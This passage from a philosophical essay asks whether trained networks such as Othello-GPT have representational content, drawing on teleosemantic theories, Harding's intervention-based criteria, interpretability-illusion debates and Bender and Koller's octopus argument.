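Neander's verdict fits the usual scientific account of vision, on which animals represent the surface features of objects before any deeper properties. Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu also supports her. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result,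 arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since otherwise no tortoise could represent anything as food.

Critics also object that Millikan's theory makes contents too detailed. Frogs benefited from catching a fly only if oxygen was present and the fly carried no infection, so the frog's signal would seem to represent those conditions too. Defenders exclude oxygen by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan excludes infection by appealing to the producer, which is the frog's visual system. Nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries information about infection, so the visual system cannot have the function of producing signals that match the absence of infection. This reply brings her somewhat closer to Neander, because what the producer can detect now helps to determine the content.

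### The later layers and the probe

To apply Millikan's theory to Othello-GPT, we can treat the earlier layers as the producer of the board code and the later layers as its consumer. Suppose training has given the later layers the function of assigning probability to legal next moves. They succeed when the "mine" direction for D5 is active on turns when the player to move has a disc on D5. If that match explains why the later layers have the weights they do, activity in that direction means that the player to move has a disc on D5.

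This provides the standard of error that the probes and edits lacked. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the activations but not in the game, the activations misrepresented the game because they no longer matched the board, and the later layers' success in training had depended on that match.

Neander's theory makes this verdict harder to reach. She holds that a state responds to something only if that thing causes it, and the board code is caused by the moves, not by the position. On a strict reading, the code would represent a pattern of moves. However, she offers her theory only for sensory states, and even there critics point out that animals judge distance from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it.

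The probe also takes the activations as input, but it is a consumer that the experimenter added. Training did not adapt the network to the probe, and removing the probe would not change any of the network's predictions. Shea describes fireflies whose flashes attract mates and also help predators find prey. The flashes carry information useful to both, but only the mates are part of a cooperative signalling system. A probe is like the predator, so even high accuracy does not give the activations content. This would change if engineers trained the network further to improve the probe's readings, because the earlier layers would then have adapted to the probe.

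### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to create functions. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do, and a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the error. They accept that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower error. They consider this difference irrelevant, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

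Other differences look more serious. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of descendants, while gradient descent adjusts a single network without choosing among competing ones. In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Justine Kingsbury applied a general account of selection to learning and concluded that many learning processes do not fit it. This is a problem for any theory that derives all functions from selection. Gradient descent also calculates each change from the effect it would have, whereas an etiological function depends on effects that earlier items actually had.

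A small example shows how much of the right kind of history remains. Let $a$ be the activation of a unit that is 1 when the opponent has a disc on E5 and the mover has one on D5, and 0 otherwise. In that case F5, if empty, is a legal move. Let $w$ be the weight that connects the unit to the network's score for F5, and $p$ the probability that the network gives F5. Let $y$ be 1 if F5 is the next move in the game and 0 if it is not. With the usual measure of error, one training step is:

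$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, a\,(y - p)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the unit is off, the weight stays the same. When the unit is on and $p$ is 0.05, the weight rises by $0.95\eta$ if F5 comes next and falls by $0.05\eta$ if another move does. The weight therefore tends to grow as long as F5 follows this pattern more than one time in twenty.

The final weight roughly reflects how often the activation coincided with a condition that made F5 likely. Millikan's method is to look for this sort of fact, a past correspondence that explains why the consumer responds as it does now. The consumer has its present form because the activation was useful, even though no variants competed. Justin Garson has proposed counting selective retention as selection even when nothing reproduces. He had mainly connections between brain cells in mind, but his proposal could plausibly cover weights too.

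Alternatively, the network could inherit its function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) allows items to have *derived* proper functions, which come from the functions of the devices that produce them. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that inherits the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention. Similarly, engineers use training algorithms to make networks that predict well, so a trained network inherits the function of predicting well.

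That function is too general to determine what any particular activation means. Shea raises the same difficulty for general-purpose learning in animals. Someone who learns a loon's song by hearing it acquires a new internal state, but the brain's general function of finding patterns does not determine whether that state tracks loons, one individual loon or a sequence of sounds. The history of particular weights is more specific, so it is a better basis for content.

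### Shea's stabilising processes

Shea avoids the question of whether learning is really selection. He says that an outcome is a *stabilised function* of a system if the system produces it now partly because of what happened when it, or its ancestors, produced it before. He recognises three processes that can stabilise an outcome:

- **Natural selection.** Bees fly to the place that corresponds to a dance because earlier bees that did so found nectar and their colonies reproduced.
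- **Persistence.** A bacterium changes direction when it meets harmful chemicals, and because this has kept it alive, it is still there to do it again.
- **Learning from feedback.** A child claps, a parent smiles, and the child becomes more likely to clap.

The processes can stabilise different behaviours. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and so acquire a function that does not help it survive. Some male spiders mate even though the female will then eat them, a behaviour that natural selection can stabilise but persistence cannot.

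Persistence is the most disputed of these processes. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* argues that a process creates a standard of success only if it favours some outcomes over their alternatives because of their consequences, and that persistence does not do this. Shea notes that by staying alive, an organism makes all its behaviour more likely, including behaviour that did not help. The dispute matters little for Othello-GPT, because Shea limits persistence to organisms. Its training must instead qualify as learning from feedback, and the example of the weight suggests that it does.

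Shea also requires outcomes to be *robust*, meaning that the system produces them in response to different inputs and under different relevant external conditions. A robust outcome that is also either stabilised or intended by a designer is a *task function*. Othello-GPT produces legal moves for a vast range of inputs. The requirement about external conditions is harder to apply to it, because nothing can interfere with a prediction once the network has made it, whereas bees reach the flowers despite obstacles and changes in the wind. Shea allows robustness to come in degrees and expects talk of representation to explain less when outcomes are less robust.

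Shea cares about how a system uses its states, but his theory gives the consumers of those states no special role, which he counts as an advantage. Brain circuits contain so many loops and cross-connections that it is often impossible to single out one part as *the* consumer of a state. Landau and Keren nevertheless credit Shea with emphasising the downstream consumers of representations.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for language models

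The argument about training is one part of a broader case. Goldstein and Levinstein do not defend a single theory of representation. They list conditions that the leading theories impose and argue that language models meet each of them:

| Condition | Their main evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes, including those on Othello-GPT |
| The states affect what the system does | Edits to the Othello board code and to grammatical features |
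| Relations among the states match relations in the world | Studies of colour and direction |
| A selective process produced the states | The way training reduces error |

They also include a condition about reasoning, which requires the states to interact in ways familiar from everyday psychology. The strategy is attractive because nobody has to decide which leading theory is correct if models satisfy all of them.

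Different rows of the table concern different networks. The best interventions are on Othello-GPT, the study of direction used GPT-3, and the argument about selection cites no experiment on any particular state. This is a difficulty because teleosemantic theories require these facts to hold of the same state. Dretske, for instance, requires the state that carries the information to have the function of carrying it. A network could have one state that carries information and another that affects the output without either meeting this requirement. Othello-GPT's board code makes a stronger case than the general argument because the probes and the edits use the same directions.

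Their argument also assigns functions to weights, but the candidate representations are activations, many of which occur only once. However, weights can have the function of producing activations that match the world according to a mapping rule, and this rule also covers new activations, just as a rule for dances covers new dances. Shea makes the same point about a brain region that becomes more active the more items a person sees. Its activity for seven items can represent seven even if the person never saw seven items while learning the task.

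Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little. They also report evidence against their view, including the incoherent street maps of Manhattan. They conclude that the case is much stronger for language models than for the vacuum cleaner.

### Swampman and the chance network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of himself, known as Swampman. The copy would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On the etiological theory his parts have no functions, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no content.

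Swampman's counterpart among neural networks is one whose weights were generated at random, without any training, but happen to match those of the trained Othello-GPT exactly. The same probes would decode the board state from its activations, and the same edits would change its moves.

Millikan and Neander defend historical theories by suggesting that a Swampman with thoughts may only seem possible. People in 1700 could similarly imagine water that was not H₂O, although such water was never possible. Papineau, who also defends these theories, replies that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

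Shea finds Millikan's reply incomplete. Generalisations about physics apply to Swampman despite his lack of history, since he would fall off a cliff just as Davidson would, so Millikan has to explain why generalisations about content don't apply to him too. Shea's own explanation uses two machines assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If neither has a history, nothing makes catching a success or missing a failure, so there is no success or failure for content to explain. The same is true of two networks produced by chance, one that always ranks legal moves highest and one that always ranks illegal moves highest. We prefer the first, but nothing about either network makes ranking legal moves highest count as working properly.

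Shea softens the result for Swampman by pointing out that he would acquire functions as soon as he began to learn and to keep himself alive. But if the chance network's weights are frozen, it could continue a million games without acquiring any content, unless someone trained it further or started using it as a move predictor. Shea recognises functions that come from people's intentions but does not use them to explain where content originally comes from. An ordinary copy of Othello-GPT differs from the chance network because its weights come from the original's training.

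The philosopher Rosa Cao observes that historical theories also fit poorly with scientific practice. A researcher can probe and edit a network without knowing how its weights arose, and would describe Othello-GPT and its chance twin in the same way. The history is hardly ever in doubt, because an orderly board code is so unlikely to arise by chance that finding one is evidence of training. Researchers can therefore usually infer the history, but this doesn't show that the explanation needs it.

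Bence Nanay defines functions without appealing to history. He holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to its owner's fitness. Shea objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances, so a system would have far too many functions. The same problem arises for a neural network, because its activations could help with countless tasks, and its training singles out one of them.

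### By-products and abandoned states

Suppose a probe can read the length of the longest row of discs from some direction in Othello-GPT's activations, but no later layer uses that direction. Millikan would deny that the direction has content, because it has no consumer. Theories that focus on the producer agree in this case. Changing the activations along that direction doesn't affect the model's error, so training cannot have shaped the direction to carry this information, which is a side effect of something else.

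A direction is harder to classify if later layers used it early in training and then stopped. It once had a function, but under theories that count only recent selection, it has lost that function, just as penguins' flippers have lost the function of flight. Many training runs shrink every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do not help to reduce the error gradually fade. Natural selection similarly maintains a useful trait by weeding out harmful mutations. Researchers who save copies of a network throughout training could find out when a direction stopped mattering.

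### A task that exists only in the prompt

A language model's weights do not change while it processes a prompt. Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space to create new pairings of codes and names, and training is unlikely to have shaped any state to match those pairings.

Derived functions could give such states content. In an example Shea uses to explain Millikan's view, evolution gave babies a mechanism for tracking the faces of whichever people they meet. When baby Zeb learns to recognise his father, Abe, the new state has the function of tracking Abe, although natural selection never involved Abe himself. Training on text may similarly have produced a mechanism for picking up pairings early in a passage and applying them later. The state that a rotated code produces would then have the function of matching whatever colour the prompt pairs with that code. This explanation requires evidence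 of that specific mechanism, because a general tendency to find patterns would leave the content as unsettled as it is in the case of the loon.

On Shea's theory, the kind of prompt matters. Worked examples give the model no feedback on its own answers. If a user corrects those answers and the model changes its behaviour as a result, the conversation looks more like learning from feedback, and Shea allows that a single episode can be enough to give a state a function. The model's state might then have a function that lasts only as long as the conversation. This result is awkward if the model processes worked examples and corrections in the same way, because two states with the same role would get their content from different sources, or one of them might have no content.

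### One layer, several consumers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that all later layers can use, so a single activation pattern may have dozens of consumers. A signal in the worm *C. elegans* also has more than one consumer. Pressure on the worm's front end triggers a balancing reflex, which would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that makes it move forward also switches off the reflex. The signal is an instruction to the muscles, but it may also serve as a report to the reflex that the worm is moving itself.

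If content depends on the consumer, one state can be right for one consumer and wrong for another. Suppose two units in Othello-GPT use the same direction, but one works properly only if the opponent has a disc on E5, while the other works properly if either player has one there. If the direction is active when the mover's disc is on E5, the state is wrong for the first unit but right for the second.

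Shea prefers to assign a common content where this gives a better explanation. The brain region that tracks the number of items responds to both sounds and objects, while other activity tracks which kind of item is present. Shea concludes that the region represents number in general, partly because this explains how people can compare a number of tones with a number of dots. By the same reasoning, the direction in Othello-GPT could mean that the opponent has a disc on E5. This content serves both units, because a square with the opponent's disc on it is occupied.

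Shea also worries that consumer theories become circular when a consumer's outputs are representations, since the success of those outputs would then depend on their content. Trained networks offer a way to avoid this circularity, because the error at the final output determines a training signal for every layer, and we can calculate that signal without knowing what the activations mean.

Having several consumers can make content more definite. Christopher Peacocke imagines a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives better because it runs faster. If the creature uses the state only for running, and running at that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, Millikan's theory implies that the state means "30 feet" and is correct, even though it looks like a useful mistake. A second use, such as aiming a stone, could reveal the mistake, because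 a stone thrown 20 feet would fall short. Othello-GPT's board code contributes to predictions of many different moves, so an error about E5 that improved one prediction would probably make others worse.

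## Testing for use and error by intervention

If an error about one square spoils the predictions that depend on it, repairing the error should improve them. Harding turned this idea into a test in 2023. She proposed three criteria for saying that a set of activation patterns represents a property of a network's inputs:

- the activations carry information about the property (*information*);
- the system uses that information to perform its task (*use*);
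- an activation pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input (*misrepresentation*).

Harding took these three criteria from existing theories and calls them building blocks, not necessary and sufficient conditions. This caution is sensible because a thermostat's metal strip seems to meet all three. If the strip is bent, the room gets too warm, and straightening it corrects the temperature. Anyone who shares Ramsey's view of detectors will therefore want further criteria.

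She also lets the experimenter define the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. This sets aside the question of where a network's functions come from, and it means that what counts as an error depends on the chosen task.

The information criterion needs only a probe whose loss on new inputs falls below some threshold. The other two need edits.

### One square, two edits

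Suppose a network like Othello-GPT predicts the next move in two positions. In both, F5 is empty and the opponent has a disc on E5. In position A, the mover has a disc on D5, so F5 is a legal move. In position B, the opponent also has D5, C5 is empty, and no other line makes F5 legal, so F5 is illegal. Each position has four legal moves. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the ideal prediction gives each legal move a probability of 0.25. If loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the legal moves, the ideal loss is 2 bits.

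An *ablate* intervention tests for use. It makes the activation pattern less informative about D5 and leaves everything else alone. Harding measures how informative a single pattern is, relative to a probe, by how certain the probe's answer is, whether or not the answer is right. If $a(h)$ is the edited version of pattern $h$, every plausible probe $g$ for the property must become less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

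Suppose the edit raises the entropy of the probe's answer in position A from 0.16 to 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585. If the later layers use the information about D5, they should now give F5 a lower probability, and the loss should rise.

A *correct* intervention tests for misrepresentation. In position B, the probe wrongly classifies D5 as "mine", and the network's top prediction is F5, an illegal move. The edit changes the activations until the plausible probes' outputs are closer to the true answer, "yours", again leaving everything else unchanged. If the wrong state for D5 caused the illegal prediction, F5 should lose most of its probability.

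| Position | D5 in the game | Probe's answer (mine / yours / empty) | Probability of F5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unedited | mine | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| A, ablated | mine | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.13 bits |
| B, unedited | yours | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.47 bits |
| B, corrected | yours | 0.07 / 0.90 / 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.03 bits |

Harding requires the output to get worse or better "in an expected way", so a change in the loss is not enough by itself. If ablating D5 had lowered the probability of some move on the far side of the board, the loss would also have risen, but probably because the edit had damaged something besides D5.

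The Othello edits are good evidence of use, but they moved accurate activations towards a false board rather than correcting an error. A test for misrepresentation would have to start from the network's own mistakes. The network trained on human games makes enough illegal moves to study. If its board can be read from its activations, an experimenter could check whether the squares relevant to an illegal move were represented wrongly, and whether correcting them stops the network from making that move. If the squares were represented correctly, the fault lies in the later layers, and the network did not misrepresent the board.

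Under Harding's test, a pattern misrepresents a property *if and only if* correcting it improves the output, but she grants elsewhere that misrepresentation does not always make performance worse. If no available move depends on D5, a wrong state for D5 does no harm, so the test misses it. The problem is worse for the rewired network that always ranks illegal moves highest. When it has D5 wrong in position B, it treats F5 as legal and gives it a low probability, which happens to be the right result, so correcting D5 would make the output worse. It seems better to treat the test as a source of evidence for misrepresentation than as a definition of it.

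### Probes as stand-ins for the later layers

Researchers can write down exactly what the later layers do to each number without knowing how those layers decode the state of D5, or whether any step of the computation corresponds to decoding it. So an edit might change the probe's reading without changing whatever the later layers respond to. The output would then stay the same, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

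Harding responds by using probes as proxies for the later layers. An *ablate* edit has to make every successful and plausible probe less certain. As a rough guide, she suggests that a plausible probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. In practice, an experimenter can train many probes and treat them as a sample of the successful and plausible ones.

Iterative null-space projection approximates this. The experimenter trains a linear probe, removes from the activations whatever the probe responds to, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, so the method assumes that the later layers decode linearly. In Othello-GPT, whether this assumption looks right depends on how the squares are labelled. An experimenter who used only linear probes for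 "black" and "white" would have found little to ablate, although the network was using the board.

An intervention's result is also harder to interpret when many layers follow the edit, because one of them may undo it. In Othello-GPT, for example, a later layer restored an edited disc. Harding suggests checking how the edit changes each later layer's provisional prediction, not only the final output.

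### One pattern, many properties

The same activation pattern carries information about 64 squares, the turn, the number of discs and much else, so an edit aimed at one of these may change others. Harding gives the example of a language model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an edit that makes the grammatical number of the nouns uncertain also makes the two verbs equally likely. This is evidence that the model uses grammatical number only if the edit hasn't also scrambled the model's analysis of which words depend on which.

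She therefore adds a *control* condition. For every other property $Y$ and every plausible probe $g_Y$, the edit must leave the probe's answer nearly unchanged:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

Nobody can check every property, but probes are cheap, so an experimenter can afford a long list. Harding also proposes building the condition into the search for the edit. At step $k$, the search would minimise

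$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_Z,\, g_Z(h_k)\big) + \sum_{Y \ne Z} \lambda_Y\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g_Y(h_0),\, g_Y(h_k)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $p_Z$ is the desired answer about the edited property, $h_0$ is the original pattern and the weights $\lambda_Y$ reflect how much each other property matters. The Othello edits of 2022 did something similar for the squares, because they compared the probe's answers with a whole altered board.

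It is less clear how to handle properties that depend on the edited one. Suppose a probe at the same layer can also detect whether F5 is legal. Changing D5 while holding the legality of F5 fixed creates a combination that no game could produce, but the result could still be informative. If the prediction for F5 changes, the later layers are deriving it from D5 and not from the legality signal that the probe found. If the prediction stays the same, they may be using a legality result that the model has already computed. The experiment would be most useful late in the game, when probes can often read the legal moves before they can read the complete board.

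Sometimes no edit will separate two properties. Harding thinks there may then be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

An experimenter could avoid designing edits by copying in the activations from another input that differs only in the relevant property. Pairs of inputs this similar are hard to find outside simple cases. More seriously, Harding notes that the method assumes the copied activations correctly represent the input they came from, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to test.

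### Standards for belief-like states

For a board square, the experimenter knows what a network should do with the information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider a harder case, an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what a language model writes. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

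- *accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know;
- *coherence*: they are consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences;
- *uniformity*: the same way of decoding them works across subjects;
- *use*: the model relies on them as one would rely on a belief.

Their earlier tests show why accuracy is not enough. Probes for truth scored over 80% on a set of common facts with no negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations. The probes were evidently detecting something that coincides with truth only on a limited range of sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

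The evidence on uniformity is also discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities differed between positive and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity depends partly on what is useful to the researcher. It can also depend on the researcher's labels. They would count a direction whose meaning flips with the subject as a different decoding scheme, and by that standard Othello-GPT's board code is uniform only under the labels "mine" and "yours".

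Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy standard to Harding's information criterion and their use standard to hers. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant because a state that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. But that follows only if the state represents truth. If it represents what most people believe, it makes no mistake when it marks a popular falsehood as "true". The coherence and uniformity standards rule out some alternatives to truth, but not this one.

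They test for use by editing the model's internal state. Suppose someone tells the model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity should make the model recommend the newspaper. In general, however, the effect of an edit is hard to predict, because true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write different things. Othello-GPT avoids this difficulty because its task is so narrow.

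### Activations that training never produced

All these tests assume that the edited network works in its usual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The researchers found the same kind of divergence in real models with three popular methods, even when the edits produced the intended behaviour.

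Divergence from natural activations can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the matrix's output is the same. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. The output may then change exactly as the experimenter predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the network's usual processing. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model by penalising edits that strayed from natural activations, and the edits still worked as well as before.

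This does not fully solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody has an independent record of which successful edits to a real network worked for the right reason. Some divergence from ordinary activations is also necessary, because only an unnatural state can separate two copies of the board that always agree on ordinary inputs. Edits to unreachable Othello boards are informative because no sequence of moves leads to those boards, but for the same reason they risk working through an accidental pathway. After these edits, the network predicted the legal moves almost perfectly. This counts against an accidental pathway, which would have to reproduce the effect of the rules on a thousand different boards.

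### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how an edit can succeed by the wrong route. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Only $h_3$ appears to carry the signal.

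An experimenter now runs the network on 1 and on 5. *Subspace patching* replaces the part of one activation pattern that lies along a chosen direction with the corresponding part of another. Patching from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). This carries variation in $h_1$ into $h_2$ and activates a pathway that no input ever uses. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same result the experimenter would get by finding where the network stores its input.

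They found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, on a task with two names. A sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops just before naming the person John hands something to, and the model has to supply "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using a method that searches for the direction that best changes the output. They searched both in a feedforward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task and in the running total to which all layers add their outputs. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

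| What the experimenters patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

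The direction in the feedforward layer has a sizeable effect, but removing the part of it that cannot affect the output by itself eliminates most of that effect. Patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the running total passes both checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They apply the same check to $h_3$, the supposedly genuine direction in the tiny network. Part of that direction is also disconnected, because some combinations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel out in the output. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so $h_3$ fails the check too. They also count an edit that switches 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, because a fall in probability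 from 0.505 to 0.5025 can register as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size matters when several components contribute to the same task.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own, and Makelov and colleagues concede that in the tiny network the distinction between genuine and illusory directions depends on the choice of coordinates. The reply explains less well why patching one direction in the feedforward layer works when patching the whole layer does not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) centers on this comparison, though it also notes that the validated direction in the running total has a larger effect than patching the whole state. It adds that a learned edit can switch on a dormant pathway without being unusually large, because the part of a difference that lies along one direction is never longer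 than the whole difference. Checking an edit's size will therefore miss some cases.

This problem is less likely to affect the Othello edits, because the experimenters found their directions by training probes to decode the board, not by searching for whatever would change the moves. The edits could still act through a dormant pathway. Patching in the whole activation pattern from a game with the altered board would help check for this, where such a game exists.

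### Any network, any algorithm

Edits can also test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm step by step. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a system implements an algorithm if some translation $\tau$ from its states to the algorithm's states, and a matching translation $\omega$ of interventions, satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

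for each permitted intervention $i$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as intervening on the algorithm directly.

In one task, a network decides whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. One algorithm for this task checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the results. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the algorithm answers "no". If the left result is then replaced with one from a run in which the left pair did not match, both results are "mismatched" and the answer changes to "yes". To test the network, the experimenter looks for a part of its activations that can be swapped between runs with the same effect. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the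 same answer as the algorithm does after the matching swap.

This looks like a much stricter test than finding a correspondence between activations and labels. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it too becomes trivial if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

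1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. Some activation at each layer would produce any given output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful translation can compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to make the network do the same.

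The experiments were more striking than the theorem because the alignment succeeded even when the network could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John using language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with small trained models that had never learned the task. When they restricted the translations to linear ones, the alignment was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and its accuracy generally rose and fell with the model's ability to do the task.

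This is Newman's objection in a new setting. Just as *some* relation among the vehicles always matches a given relation in the world, *some* translation can make a network's responses to interventions match an algorithm's. Interventions test what would happen and not just what does happen, but they can't rule out invented correspondences if the experimenter is free to invent the interventions as well.

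The remedies are also similar. The experimenter can limit the permitted translations in advance and test the chosen one on new cases. The powerful translation failed on names that had not appeared in its training. Restricting translations to linear ones helps, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to set the limit there. Even a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. The Othello edits do well on both counts, because adding a fixed direction is a very limited kind of edit and it worked on boards that were not used to find the direction.

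### What a successful edit leaves open

For a structuralist, editing D5 and seeing the right moves change establishes that the board code guides the network's output and that the network's success depends on the code being accurate, but not that the later layers use relations *between* squares. Harding's framework suggests testing for this by editing the relation between two squares' codes and controlling for the disc on each square. The experimenter would bring the codes of two distant squares closer together while every probe still gave the right disc for every square. A network with separate weights for each line should make the same predictions as before, whereas one that traces lines by using the similarity of the codes should start predicting illegal moves involving those squares.

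For a consumer theorist, the same edit identifies the later layers as consumers of the board code and shows which condition must hold for them to succeed. A *correct* intervention on a real mistake would also connect a particular failure to a particular wrong state. But both results are relative to a task the experimenter chose, and a consumer theorist also requires that the network acquired the task through its history, which no edit can show.

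An edit can work through a dormant pathway, one that no training input ever activated. Training cannot have shaped the later layers to use such a pathway, so the edit's effect is not evidence about their function. To test whether training did shape the later layers to use a code, researchers could repeat the edit on copies of the network saved during training. If ablating the board code does little damage at first but more as the network learns to avoid illegal moves, that would be good evidence that the later layers came to depend on the code because it was accurate.

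## World or text: what the state is about

Training might lead the later layers of a language model to use a particular state whenever a prompt asks for the capital of Poland. That state corresponds to a political fact, that Warsaw is the capital, and to a fact about writing, that people who have written "the capital of Poland is" nearly always write "Warsaw" next. Swapping in the state for Kraków will change the answer whichever fact the state is about. Williams and colleagues list as an open question about content whether language models represent real-world entities or only how words are distributed in text.

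Correlation can't settle whether the state is about the world or about text, because the state carries information about both. Structural match alone can't either, because the structure of language resembles that of geography, so whatever matches one will roughly match the other. Accounts that tie content to success do better, but their answer depends on how success is measured, which is disputed for a system that only reads and writes text.

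### An octopus on the telegraph cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

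The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it cannot connect the words with bears or sticks.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs expressions $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ that people use them to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. Training on text supplies only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the training data contain too little to learn the pairing from.

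They also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. That counts against the prediction that such a system's answers would reveal its lack of understanding, but chatbots are not a clean test because they also learn from human feedback and often from images. Their success does not count against the claim about meaning, since an octopus that had overheard many more conversations could give good advice about sticks without ever having encountered one.

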